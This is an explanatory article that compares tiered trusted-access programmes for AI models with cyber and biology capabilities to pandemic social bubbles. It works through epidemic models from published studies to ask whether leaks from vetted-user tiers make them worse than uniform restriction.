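# Tiered Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities Compared with Social Bubbles: Do Leaks Make It Worse than Uniform Restriction?

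## Trusted-access programmes, social bubbles and the question that links them

In a trusted-access programme, an AI developer gives vetted users a model, or a setting of a model, with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Safeguards limit what the model will do for a user, and include refusals, filters that block requests, rerouting to a weaker model, and account monitoring. The main programmes concern cybersecurity and biology, where the skills of recent models help people who protect hospital networks or design drugs, but would also help someone attack a hospital or build a weapon. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) calls "an identity and trust-based framework". By June, the leading laboratories were converging on what Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, called "selective access", and organisations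 had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for admission.

Developers look at who is asking because the text of a request often does not show its purpose, and a filter that checks only the text has to treat identical requests alike. OpenAI gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may intend either to fix the code or to exploit it. Anthropic made the same point about biology in June 2026, when it launched its first pair of public and restricted models, saying that a query that is useful coming from a researcher could be dangerous coming from someone else.

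### The developer's choice

A developer whose model has a dangerous capability can withhold that capability from everyone outside the company, release the model with the same safeguards for all users, or lower the safeguards for vetted users only. The first two are both uniform restriction, meaning the same limit for everyone, but they have very different drawbacks. Full withholding prevents attackers from misusing the capability through the developer's service, but it also prevents software maintainers from using it to find bugs before attackers do. Equal safeguards let everyone use the model, but someone has to decide how strict those safeguards should be.

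Strict filters catch some harmless requests. Anthropic said this would happen with its June model, Claude Fable 5, whose filters it tuned to be cautious, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about computer intrusion, so a professional network-testing team would trigger the filters far more often. Looser filters would interrupt that team less, but they would also catch fewer requests from attackers.

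The current example of lower safeguards for vetted users is a pair of models that Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model and that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. In most applications, according to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a query that triggers the cybersecurity safeguards goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and one that triggers the biology safeguards goes to Claude Opus 5. Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply through verification programmes to use Mythos, which answers without those interventions. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. They barely differ on ordinary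 work. In the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

A tier is one level of access within such a programme, with its own entry conditions and safeguards. A member is a person or organisation that the developer has approved for a tier, and everyone else is an outsider to that tier. Someone can be a member of one tier and an outsider to another. In June Anthropic planned a biology tier that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so a virologist in the programme would have been a member for questions about proteins but an outsider for questions about breaking into servers.

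The restrictions have changed quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, to a limited group of cyberdefenders and makers of critical software, with no public version. A public version followed in June. The company later suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which left members with no more access than outsiders. Anthropic reports that it then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

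A tier could be undermined by leaks, in which a capability reserved for members is used by or for an outsider. A thief might take over a member's account, or an employee of a member organisation might run a query for a friend. Neither can happen under full withholding or equal safeguards, because those arrangements have no members. They have other weaknesses, however. For example, a thief could steal a fully withheld model from its developer, and users could get past equal safeguards with jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat them). Fable's users can attempt jailbreaks whether or not Mythos exists. A fair test of tiered access therefore has to count only the leaks that the tier adds.

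### Why a tier looks like a social bubble

A social bubble is a small group whose members keep meeting one another while cutting contact with everyone else. The idea became familiar during the COVID-19 pandemic as a way to keep some company. *Household bubbles and COVID-19 transmission* (2021) examined "support bubbles", which joined a person living alone to one other household, and temporary "Christmas" bubbles between households. Support bubbles had a small effect on transmission, but the disease could become extremely hard to control if every household formed a bubble.

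An access tier works much like a social bubble. Its members use the full capability much as they would if nobody were worried about it, while the developer restricts what crosses the boundary. Both boundaries are porous, because people in a bubble still take the bus and people at a member company still have friends, contractors and passwords through which access can leak. Both arrangements are appealing because people don't have to give up all company and defenders don't have to give up the tool. In either case, a sceptic can ask whether a simpler rule for everybody would have protected more people.

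Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, use a pandemic analogy for AI access. They describe giving highly capable models to a trusted few as "a kind of quarantine" that gives defenders a head start. They focus on how defenders use that time, because a head start is of little use if nobody patches the software, just as a lockdown is of little use without a way out of it. They do not use an epidemic model or ask whether a leaky quarantine could protect less than a milder rule for everyone. Answering that question requires some way of counting what crosses the boundary between the trusted group and everyone else.

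### A small epidemic model

Epidemiologists often start by sorting a population into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people have had it and can no longer catch or spread it. The disease can spread only through contact between an infected and a susceptible person, and each such contact has some probability of transmitting it. Infected people recover at some average rate.

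Suppose an infected person stays infectious for ten days, meets four people a day, and has a one-in-twenty chance of infecting each of them. When nobody is immune, that person causes an average of 10 × 4 × 1/20 = 2 new cases. This average is called the reproduction number, and an outbreak grows only if it is above 1. Here, 100 cases lead to 200, then 400, then 800. If everyone halves their contacts to two a day, the number falls to 1 and each case only replaces itself.

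Small differences near the threshold have large effects. With 2.2 contacts a day, the reproduction number is 1.1, and new cases double about every seven rounds of infection while most people remain susceptible. With 1.8 contacts a day, it is 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. A few gaps in a precaution may therefore decide whether it works, since removing 45% of contacts can fail to stop an outbreak that removing 55% would stop.

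The same bookkeeping shows how a bubble can protect people. Once someone has infected three members of a ten-person bubble, further meetings with those three cannot produce new cases, whereas the same number of meetings with strangers might. This protection depends on lasting immunity. Gozzi, Scudeler and colleagues (2021), in *Self-initiated behavioral change and disease resurgence on activity-driven networks*, point out that when people can be reinfected, repeated contact within groups helps a disease spread.

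### Two findings from one paper

In the same paper, Gozzi and colleagues compare bubbles with a plainer rule. They imagine a population in which government restrictions cut a first wave short, so few people are immune. When the restrictions end, people choose their own precautions. In one scenario, which the paper calls activity reduction, people reduce their contacts both inside and outside their group. In the other, they form bubbles: they keep the same number of contacts but have more of them within their own group. Compliance, the share of people who adopt the change, can be below 100% in both scenarios.

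Contacts in this population form an activity-driven network, a model of changing contacts in which each person becomes active at their own rate, called their activity, and then links to others. Most people have low activity and a few have very high activity. The reproduction number depends on this unevenness as well as on the average.

One finding is that a minority of very active people who do not change their behaviour may cancel out the efforts of the large majority. The other is that imperfect social bubbles may protect less than a general reduction in contacts.

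These are separate findings, and the paper's abstract numbers them separately. The result about very active people rests on a formula for a network without bubbles, where people link to partners at random. The result about bubbles rests on computer simulations of a population divided into groups. The claim that bubbles fail because of a few very active members would need its own evidence. Both results are theoretical. Gozzi and colleagues explored how the model behaves under a range of settings without fitting it to data, and they warn against reading it as a precise picture of the pandemic.

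### Three questions in one

Whether leaks make tiered access worse than uniform restriction depends on the answers to three narrower questions.

Any comparison between bubbles and a general reduction in contacts depends on the baseline. A household in lockdown that joins a bubble adds contacts, while a person with an ordinary social life who retreats into one gives up contacts outside it. Gozzi and colleagues study the second case and compare it with people who see less of everybody. The baseline matters for tiers too. Compared with full withholding, a tier gives members a capability that nobody had before, so any leak from it is a new risk. Compared with equal safeguards that are loose enough for professionals to work with, a tier may take capability away from a great many outsiders, so it could leak a fair amount and still do better than those safeguards. The closest counterpart of the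 general reduction is probably a set of equal safeguards under which everyone loses something, while full withholding is more like a lockdown.

Do very active participants cause the difference? For AI access, activity would be the rate at which an account uses a model, and one company running agents around the clock can easily exceed the combined use of a thousand occasional users. If heavy users account for most of the harm from an imperfect boundary, a developer could keep the tier and monitor or cap those accounts. If bubbles still do worse when very active people comply as readily as everyone else, much of the problem would remain even with caps.

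Either result may not hold for access to a model. The reproduction number measures how many further cases each case causes on average, and an infected person can infect others without deciding to. An outsider who gets a single answer through a friend's account may or may not pass it on. One who gets a working password can sell it to fifty people, until somebody notices and the developer shuts the account. Nobody appears to have published an epidemic model of AI access that would settle how often each of these happens. Anyone who applies the 2021 results to Fable and Mythos is arguing by analogy and has to show that each assumption still holds.

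## Why a few very active people can undo the caution of the rest

Gozzi and colleagues derived this finding using activity-driven networks, which Perra, Gonçalves and colleagues introduced in *Activity driven modeling of time varying networks* (2012). Most earlier network models began with a map of who is connected to whom. Such a map suits the internet, whose connections last, but not conversations or phone calls, which end quickly. Perra and colleagues' model begins with how often each person starts an interaction and generates the connections from that.

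The researchers first measured how unevenly people behave in three large records: people publishing in a physics journal, Twitter users exchanging messages, and actors appearing in films and television series. They divided each person's interactions in a given period by the total for everyone. All three distributions were broad and skewed, with many people doing little and a few doing a great deal. The shape hardly changed with the length of the period, so it is a reasonable basis for a model.

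### Building the network step by step

A person's activity, a, is the probability that they start contacts in a given time step. Gozzi and colleagues draw these values from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. In their examples, activity ranges from 0.001 to 1, and the number of people at each level is proportional to a^−2.1. The mean activity is about 0.0055, but half the population is below about 0.0019 and goes more than 500 steps, on average, between starting contacts. A person with an activity of 1 starts contacts at every step.

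Each step begins with no links. Everyone who becomes active links to m other people, picked at random from the whole population, including those who are inactive. The disease can pass along a link regardless of which person started the contact. All the links disappear before the next step, and past contacts don't affect who meets next.

Over many steps, the most active people accumulate far more contacts than anyone else. They become hubs because they keep starting contacts, since nobody in this basic version prefers them as partners.

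Perra and colleagues used simulations to show why the links have to vanish. When they combined 20 or 40 steps of contacts into one permanent network, they got misleading estimates of both the point at which an epidemic takes off and its size. A permanent network keeps every link available, although most of the real contacts would already be over.

### Activity counts twice

For this network the reproduction number has a short formula:

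R0 = m(λ/μ)(⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩)

Here m is the number of links an active person makes, and λ is the probability that a contact between an infected and a susceptible person transmits the disease. An infected person recovers in a given step with probability μ, so an infection lasts 1/μ steps on average. The mean activity is ⟨a⟩, and ⟨a²⟩ is the second moment of activity, which is the mean of the squares of each person's activity.

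The two terms in the bracket correspond to the two ways an infected person can meet somebody. Other people may pick them, which happens equally often to everyone, at an average rate of m⟨a⟩ per step. Or they may start the contact themselves, at a rate that depends on their own activity. If infected people were a random sample of the population, this second rate would also average m⟨a⟩. But very active people catch the disease more often because they meet more people, and once infected they also start more of the contacts that pass it on. Activity therefore counts twice, which is why it is squared. The equations of Perra and colleagues imply that, early in an outbreak, the average activity of infected people settles at √⟨a²⟩.

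In the example of Gozzi and colleagues, √⟨a²⟩ is about 0.0247, or 4.5 times the mean activity. They set m to 2 and μ to 0.01, so an infection lasts 100 steps on average. In that time, a typical infected person starts 4.9 contacts and receives 1.1. If about one contact in five transmits the disease, those six contacts produce 1.2 new cases, which is the paper's baseline reproduction number. If everyone had the mean activity of 0.0055, the same disease would have a reproduction number of 0.44 and would die out.

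Suppose, for example, that nine in ten people start one contact a week and the tenth starts eleven. The mean is 2 and the mean of the squares is 13, so the bracket is 2 + √13, or about 5.6. It falls only to 5.1 if the nine all halve their contacts, but to 2 if the tenth drops to one contact a week instead.

### How many people have to comply

The reproduction number therefore depends heavily on who complies. Gozzi and colleagues compare a pattern in which compliance is unrelated to activity with one in which people comply in order from least to most active, so the most active do not change their behavior. They give the example of people whose jobs make it hard to cut contacts.

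A chart in the paper shows that the second pattern requires almost perfect compliance, but the paper does not give the percentages. The figures below are calculated from its formulas and parameters, with a baseline R0 of 1.2 and compliers who reduce their activity to a tenth of its usual level (g = 0.1), whether or not they are infected.

Suppose a random share p of people comply. Average activity is then (1 − p) + 0.1p, or 1 − 0.9p, times its usual level. If healthy and infected people comply at the same rate, the published formula reduces to R0 = 1.2 × (1 − 0.9p), so R0 equals 1 when p is about 18.5%.

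The formula behind that figure averages over healthy people and infected people separately, as if each person decided afresh whether to comply on falling ill. If the same people comply throughout, the original formula for R0 still works once a is replaced by each person's effective activity b, which is 0.1a for people who comply and a for everyone else. The mean is then multiplied by 1 − 0.9p, but the second moment is multiplied by 1 − 0.99p, since the square of 0.1 is 0.01. With these values, R0 reaches 1 at about 27.7% compliance. This is higher than the earlier figure because people who ignore the advice while healthy catch the disease more often and then ignore the advice while infected. Mancastroppa, Burioni and colleagues (2020), in *Active and inactive quarantine in epidemic spreading on adaptive activity-driven networks*, found more generally that people who stay highly active both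 when healthy and when infected help an epidemic spread.

When compliance follows activity, it has to reach about 99.4%. Take the case in which everyone complies except the most active 0.65%, who are the people with an activity above about 0.091. Before anybody changes, this small group starts 27% of all contacts and accounts for 89% of the second moment. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The mean effective activity is 0.1 × 73% + 27%, or about 34% of the original mean, which gives 0.0019.
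- The second moment is 0.01 × 11% + 89%, or about 89% of the original, and its square root is 0.0233.
- The bracket in the formula falls from 0.0302 to 0.0252, so R0 is 1.2 × 0.0252/0.0302, or almost exactly 1.

(Anyone checking this against the paper should know that one printed equation, for the growth in the number of infected people, adds a term that it should subtract. The definition of α_p a few lines later has the right sign, and the calculation uses that.)

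The same formulas give the reproduction number at other levels of compliance.

| Share who comply | Random, decided afresh on infection | Random, same people throughout | Least active first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| 99% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.03 |

If the least active people comply first, compliance by the first half of the population barely lowers R0. By the time R0 falls to 1, people have given up about two thirds of the contacts they used to start. If the people who comply are instead chosen at random and stay the same throughout, R0 falls to 1 when they have given up a quarter of the contacts.

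Gozzi and colleagues checked their formulas with simulations of a million people, in which those who complied cut their activity by 20% when healthy and by 90% when infected. Outbreaks took off at about the predicted point. When compliance depended on how active people were, the share of people complying could vary widely with very little effect on the size of the epidemic.

A strict cut-off, where everyone below a certain level of activity complies and nobody above it does, is an extreme assumption. Gozzi and colleagues describe it as a simplification that shows how activity and compliance might interact. Real compliance probably lies somewhere between the last two columns of the table, and even a fairly weak link between activity and refusal would push the requirement above 27.7%.

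Other kinds of clustering may matter much less. *A data-driven analysis of the impact of non-compliant individuals on epidemic diffusion* (2025) placed non-compliers on maps of city contacts, using known links between political affiliation and non-compliance with health advice. Districts with more non-compliers had worse epidemics, but citywide results differed only modestly from those with non-compliers spread evenly. Gozzi and colleagues varied how many contacts non-compliers started rather than where they lived.

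### Restricting the most active is cheap

Conversely, with the same parameters, R0 falls to 1 if the most active 0.035% of people (about 35 in a population of 100,000) cut their activity to a tenth and nobody else changes anything. The total number of contacts falls by less than 5%.

Research on immunisation had suggested this years earlier. Liu, Perra and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Contagion Processes in Time-Varying Networks*, compared ways of choosing whom to immunise on an activity-driven network. Immunising a random share p of people multiplies the reproduction number by 1 − p, so immunising a random tenth of the population reduces that number by a tenth. Choosing the most active people first works far better. In one set of simulations, immunising the most active 1% ended the epidemic, and in another, immunising the most active 0.3% more than doubled the infectiousness a disease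 needed to spread.

Health authorities rarely know who is most active, so Liu and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They picked people at random, watched their contacts for a while, and immunised one contact of each. Very active people appear among other people's contacts unusually often, so the method finds many of them. It worked much better than random immunisation, though less well than immunising the most active people directly.

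The same ranking appeared when they simulated a contagion on records of almost five million real calls among 93,190 phone users in one city. This is a useful check because real callers phone the same people repeatedly and in bursts, which the basic model leaves out.

Immunisation protects people whether or not they would have fallen ill. Authorities can also restrict only infected people, who are few early in an outbreak. In the random-compliance formula, a given proportional cut in activity has the same effect on R0 whether healthy or infected people make it, so Gozzi and colleagues favour asking more of infected people and finding them quickly through testing and tracing.

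In *Preserving system activity while controlling epidemic spreading in adaptive temporal networks* (2024), Mancastroppa, Vezzani and colleagues studied sick leave, a policy of this kind. In their model, infected people on sick leave stop initiating contacts, but others can still contact them. A uniform policy makes everyone equally likely to take leave when infected, while a targeted policy reserves leave for the people who are most active when healthy.

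Uniform leave noticeably raised the epidemic threshold, the infectiousness a disease needs to spread, only when more than about 75% of people took it. Targeted leave did so from about 5% when activity was very uneven. With the activity distribution from the earlier example, the paper's formulas show that if 5% of people take leave when infected, R0 falls by between 2% and 3% under the uniform policy and by about 74% under the targeted one. At 75% uptake, the uniform policy cuts R0 by about 47%.

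These percentages are consistent with the 27.7% in the earlier example. In that example, healthy people also cut their contacts, and R0 had to fall only from 1.2 to 1. A uniform sick-leave policy could achieve that small reduction with uptake well below 75%, but a disease with a reproduction number of 3 would need much more.

Targeting also disrupted ordinary life less. In simulations where activity was very uneven and the policy covered 30% of people, at most 3% to 5% of the population was absent at once under targeted leave, compared with 10% to 20% under uniform leave. But the burden falls on particular people, some of whom may be hard to spare. Mancastroppa and colleagues give teachers, doctors and nurses as examples of people whose jobs require different numbers of contacts, and also consider the case where some very active people keep working while infected.

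If one in ten of the targeted people carries on as usual, the reduction falls from 74% to about 58%, again using the published formula with 5% of the population taking leave. That is still far better than uniform leave, and the advantage disappears only when exceptions are so common that the policy barely selects anyone.

### When the advantage shrinks or vanishes

All of this depends on activity being very uneven. A higher exponent in the activity distribution means fewer very active people, and when everyone is about equally active, targeting particular people has no advantage. Mancastroppa and colleagues find that targeted and uniform leave become equally weak once the exponent is about 3.5 or higher. (They write the exponent as ν + 1, so their cut-off is ν = 2.5.) Many measured human systems have exponents between 1.3 and 2.5, and Gozzi and colleagues use 2.1.

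The compliance example changes just as much. With an exponent of 3.5 and the other assumptions unchanged, including the baseline R0 of 1.2, about 24% of people have to comply if compliance is random. If the least active people comply first, about 49% have to comply, compared with 99.4% before. Very active people still matter, but they can no longer undo the caution of nearly everyone else. Whether 49% or 99.4% is the better guide depends on whether AI use is as concentrated as phone calls or film roles.

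Popularity can make the imbalance worse. In the basic model everyone is equally likely to be picked as a partner, but people who start many contacts may also attract many. *Epidemic Spreading on Activity-Driven Networks with Attractiveness* (2017) found that a disease spreads more easily when starting and attracting contacts are positively correlated, and less easily when the correlation is negative. For the case where the two are strictly proportional, a formula in the 2020 quarantine paper gives a reproduction number about seven times that of the basic model, using the parameters of the earlier example.

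Contagion may also need more than one source, as when a person takes up a rumour only after hearing it from two friends at once. In *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each person one activity level for meetings of two and another for meetings of three, where having two infected companions carries an extra risk. Immunising active people still worked better than immunising at random, but the best people to choose depended on timing. It was better to immunise those who started many meetings of two while infections were rare, and those who started many meetings of three once infections were common. Delay also raised the share of people who had to be immunised. With a third of the population immunised at random, an outbreak died out if few people had been infected beforehand and persisted if many had.

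The most important exception is when spread goes in only one direction. A handshake can infect either person, but a malicious message harms only its recipient. Gozzi and Perra (2025), in *Controlling the spread of deception-based cyber-threats on time-varying networks*, modelled a company in which hijacked accounts send such messages to colleagues, who may be fooled and spread the attack further. When all employees are equally easy to fool, the reproduction number is m(λ/μ)⟨a⟩, which doesn't depend on the second moment of activity. Employees who send more messages can spread the attack to more colleagues, but they are no more likely to be fooled themselves.

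That weakens the finding about the uncooperative few. With the same baseline of 1.2 and the same cut to a tenth, but with infection travelling only from the person who starts the contact, compliance in order of activity has to reach about 66% instead of 99.4%. Random compliance has to reach 18.5%, and this time that figure holds even if the same people comply throughout.

Targeting the most active people still means restricting very few, however. In the one-way version of the example, it is enough for the top 0.27% to cut their activity to a tenth. Gozzi and Perra found a similar advantage when they asked which employees a company should train to recognise malicious messages, assuming that training gives complete protection. Training the most active 1% did more than training 10% chosen at random or 10% chosen from those who had failed a simulated phishing test. Choosing from those who had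 failed the test was only slightly better than choosing at random.

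## The finding that imperfect bubbles protect less than a general reduction

In the basic activity-driven network, active people pick partners from the whole population, so nobody has a group to withdraw into. To study bubbles, Gozzi and colleagues switched to a network that Nadini, Sun and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Epidemic spreading in modular time-varying networks*, where everyone belongs to one fixed group. People still become active at their own rates, but each link goes to a random member of their own group with a set probability, and otherwise to a random person outside it.

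### The two policies in the simulations

The simulations have 100,000 people in groups of ten, with 1% infected at the start. Before anybody changes their behaviour, 60% of links stay inside the group. Under both policies, 60% of people comply. Gozzi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and reported the median outbreak size, which is the share of people who had been infected by the end.

Under the general reduction, healthy people who comply start 20% fewer contacts and infected people who comply start 90% fewer, both inside and outside their group. Under the bubble policy, people who comply cut only their outside contacts by those percentages and replace them with contacts inside their own group, so the share of contacts inside the group rises from 60% to 68% for healthy people and to 96% for infected people. Gozzi and colleagues chose the same percentages for both policies so that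 the change in behaviour would be the same size.

The bubble policy led to larger outbreaks than the general reduction, both when people complied at random and when they complied in order from least to most active. Gozzi and colleagues conclude that the general reduction works better across the range of parameters they studied.

This finding only ranks two precautions, and a bubble probably still protects people better than no precaution. Nadini and colleagues kept everyone's activity fixed and found that outbreaks shrank as more links stayed inside groups. They also simulated a disease on ten years of co-authorship records among 96,940 physicists, and then on a shuffled version without the communities. The disease infected fewer people on the real network, although it had to be about equally infectious to spread widely on either network.

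### The same outside contacts, and more inside ones

Matching the percentages doesn't make the two policies equally strict. Suppose someone normally starts ten contacts, six with their group and four with other people. Under either policy, they start 3.2 outside contacts if they comply while healthy and 0.4 if they comply while infected. Only their contacts inside the group differ. The table, calculated from the paper's parameters, shows this for people who comply, as shares of their normal activity.

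| Contacts a person starts | No precautions | General reduction | Bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, inside the group | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Healthy, outside the group | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Infected, inside the group | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Infected, outside the group | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The bubble policy is thus the general reduction plus some extra meetings inside the group. These meetings add 0.20 of normal activity for a healthy person and 0.90 for an infected one. Gozzi and colleagues do not describe their result this way, but this description follows from their parameters. People who don't comply behave identically under both policies, so their behavior adds nothing to the difference between them.

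If two equally active people in the same group both comply, and one is infected and the other healthy, either can start a meeting. They meet at a rate proportional to 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54 under the general reduction and 0.68 + 0.96 = 1.64 under the bubble policy, about three times as high. Roughly four fifths of the difference comes from infected people who keep seeing their group. The bubble policy makes these meetings more frequent than they would be without any precautions, when the figure would be 1.20.

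Extra meetings of this kind are very unlikely to reduce an outbreak. Gutfraind (2010), in *Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Epidemiological Models on Networks*, proved that when infection gives lasting immunity, adding contacts to a network never lowers the average outbreak size. His proof covers a simpler model, with a fixed network and infections that last one time step, though he expects similar models to behave the same way. The result probably holds here too, because the rate at which a given infected person meets a given healthy one doesn't depend on how many other people are ill. If so, the chosen parameters determined which policy would do worse in the main comparison before any simulation was run, and the simulations measured by how much.

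Gutfraind also describes an exception in which a more infectious disease can infect fewer people, because people break off all contact once they see two infected neighbours. Similarly, if many members of a bubble were visibly sick, the others might stay at home out of fear. Gozzi and colleagues leave this out, since the people in their simulations respond to their own infection but not to anyone else's.

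### How extra cases get out of the group

It may seem odd that meetings within a group of ten can endanger everyone else. A formula from Ball, Pellis and Trapman (2014), in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II*, helps to explain it. In their model, people belong to households and also meet random members of the population:

R* = μ_G(1 + μ_H)

R*, the household reproduction number, is the average number of other households that one infected household infects. An infected person infects μ_G people outside the household on average, and the first case in a household leads to μ_H further cases inside it.

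Suppose each infected person infects 0.3 people outside their group. If the first case in a group leads to one more, the group has two cases and infects 0.6 other groups, so the outbreak dies out. If the first case leads to three more, the group has four cases and infects 1.2 other groups, so the outbreak grows. It grows because four people can now carry the disease out of the group instead of two, even though everyone is as careful outside the group as before.

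The formula assumes that all infected people make the same average number of outside contacts, so it can't give exact figures for a network where activity is very uneven. But *Household bubbles and COVID-19 transmission* found the same effect in a model built on British household sizes. The model gave each person one outside contact and merged households into larger groups. The household reproduction number was 0.79 without bubbles, 1.38 when every household joined one other, and 1.81 when every household joined two others.

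They also estimated that if half of all households formed bubbles, people could offset the added risk by giving up about a quarter of their outside contacts. A bubble of four people would go from four outside contacts to three.

### Tighter bubbles

Gozzi and colleagues also tested stricter bubbles. They had infected people who complied keep 99% of their links inside the group, and raised the inside share for healthy people who complied from 60% towards 100%. The bubble policy still led to a larger outbreak than a general reduction at every point. The ratio between the two outbreaks is plotted on a scale marked from 1.0 to 1.8, which suggests that the bubble outbreak was never twice as large. When compliance was random, the ratio fell as healthy people kept more of their links inside the group. It did not fall in this way when the most active people were the ones who didn't comply.

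These bubbles were still far from closed, because four in ten people ignored the policy. If 60% of infected people comply and keep 99% of their links inside their groups, infected people as a whole still direct about 17% of their normal activity outside. If those who comply keep only 96% of their links inside, the figure is about 18%, so the stricter rule changes little. With random compliance, only about 0.6% of groups of ten consist entirely of people who comply. Even those groups aren't safe, because people in the model can't refuse a contact that someone else starts.

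Even so, this test may be stronger evidence against bubbles than the main comparison. Gozzi and colleagues do not restate how much people in this test cut their activity under the general reduction. If the cuts were still 20% and 90%, the strictest bubbles had fewer outside contacts than the general reduction and still did worse. Healthy people, including those who didn't comply, would have started outside contacts at about 0.16 of their normal activity in the strictest bubbles, compared with 0.35 under the general reduction. The parameters alone would not guarantee that result, because the bubble policy would then remove some contacts and add others.

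In another test, Gozzi and colleagues varied how closed the groups were to begin with, from a baseline of about 20% of links inside to about 80%. People who complied again made cuts of 20% and 90%. The difference between the policies shrank as the groups became more closed. (Readers of the preprint that Gozzi and colleagues posted in November 2020 will not find this test, which they added before publication.)

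They explain that loose bubbles leave too many links between groups even after people cut some of them. The contact arithmetic supports this. The bubble policy adds the same 0.20 and 0.90 of normal activity inside the group at every baseline. But a healthy person who complies starts outside contacts at 0.64 of their normal activity when 20% of contacts are inside the group at baseline, and at only 0.16 when 80% are. Extra cases in a more closed group therefore have fewer chances to spread outside it. More of the extra meetings are also redundant, because members of a closed group already see one another often.

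### Very active people are not the reason

The simulations do not support the idea that bubbles fail because a few very active members break them. Gozzi and colleagues report that the difference between the policies was clearer when compliance was random than when the most active people failed to comply. If those people's non-compliance made bubbles the worse policy, concentrating non-compliance among them should have widened the gap.

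The gap between the two policies narrows when the least active people comply first, because people who don't comply do the same things under either policy. Suppose the least active 60% of people comply. With the activity distribution in the paper, these are the people with an activity below about 0.0023, and they start only about 16% of all contacts. Neither policy changes the other 84%, so the two outbreaks are similar. When a random 60% comply, they start about 60% of all contacts, so it matters much more whether they see less of everyone or move their contacts into their group.

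Highly active people who don't comply therefore weaken both policies. Gozzi and colleagues take the pattern as further evidence that these people drive the spread. That explains why both outbreaks are larger when they ignore the advice, but not why the outbreak is larger under bubbles than under a general reduction.

A health authority that persuaded the most active people to comply would probably shrink the outbreak under either policy, but it would not remove the disadvantage of bubbles. Gozzi and colleagues do not report a simulation of the grouped network in which everybody complies. Even with full compliance, though, the bubble policy would add the same contacts inside each group and remove none outside, as long as people made the 20% and 90% cuts.

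### Fully closed groups

The result applies to imperfect bubbles. If everyone complies and every link stays inside a bubble, the disease can't leave the bubbles where it started. If 1% of people are initially infected at random, a bubble of ten has no infected member with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so at most about 9.6% of the population can be infected, however infectious the disease is.

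The real total would probably be well below that ceiling, because many people in this model start contacts so rarely that the infection would die out in some groups before it reached every member.

A general reduction has no such ceiling, but it can still do better than 9.6%. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone mixes evenly and 1% of people are infected at the start, an outbreak with a reproduction number of 0.9 eventually reaches about 7% of the population. At 0.95, it reaches just under 10%. By that rough standard, fully closed groups are certain to do better only if the general reduction leaves the reproduction number above about 0.95. Closed groups are most valuable when a disease is so infectious that no tolerable reduction in contacts would stop it.

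Groups can prevent a large outbreak without being perfectly closed. In Ball and colleagues' model, a group of ten can have at most ten cases, so R* stays below 1 however often members meet one another, as long as each infected person infects fewer than 0.1 people outside the group on average. But if members meet so often that one case usually infects the whole group, only slightly more leakage than this would push R* above 1.

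### What the model leaves out

Gozzi and colleagues had to use simulations for the bubble comparison because nobody had a general formula for the point at which a disease takes off in this network. Nadini and colleagues had derived equations for it, but these depend on how activity within each group compares with activity in the whole population, and one very active member can change that comparison a lot in a group of ten. The result is therefore secure only for the simulated settings, which had one group size and one level of compliance.

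A more recent study, *Household Bubbling Strategies for Epidemic Control and Social Connectivity* (2026), does derive formulas for the epidemic threshold, but for a different network. In that network, all members of a household are connected to one another, and only those who work have contacts outside the household.

Besides the lack of calibration to data, Gozzi and colleagues list several omissions, including age differences, links between separate populations, and people who spread the disease before they have symptoms or without ever having any. The last omission matters most for the comparison with bubbles because people in the model change their behaviour as soon as they are infected. Someone who didn't know they were infected would keep behaving like a healthy person under either policy. For two equally active people in the same group, the meeting rate would then be 0.48 + 0.48 =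 0.96 under the general reduction and 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.36 under the bubble policy. The bubble would still be worse, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3. Outside contacts would also be more frequent under both policies, so the disease would have more chances to spread beyond the group.

The assumption about people who do know they are infected is also questionable. In the simulated bubbles, their contacts inside the group rise from 0.60 of their normal activity before the epidemic to 0.96. A real bubble might ask sick members to stay away from everyone. Under the UK's rules, for example, if someone in a bubble tested positive, the other members counted as household contacts. If infected people cut all their contacts by 90% while healthy people kept to their bubble, the meeting rate would be 0.68 + 0.06 = 0.74, much closer to the 0.54 of the general reduction than to the 1.64 of the simulated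 bubble. Gozzi and colleagues did not test this combination, which would let healthy people keep all their contacts and might avoid most of the added risk.

They also did not compare bubbles with the same number of contacts spread more widely. Willem, Abrams and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *The impact of contact tracing and household bubbles on deconfinement strategies*. In their model, which was calibrated to Belgian data, bubbles substantially reduced hospital admissions.

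## Studies in which bubbles do better, and what they compare them with

*The effectiveness of social bubbles as part of a Covid-19 lockdown* (Leng, White and colleagues, 2021) makes several comparisons in a single model, including the kind Willem and colleagues made. Bubbles did well in some of these comparisons and badly in another.

The model simulates 10,000 households, matched to the census of England and Wales, in a lockdown with a reproduction number of 0.8. Eligible households may then pair up. In the base case, every one of them finds a partner and stays with it, and the transmission rate between paired households is half the rate within a household. Everyone still has a small risk of infection from the wider community.

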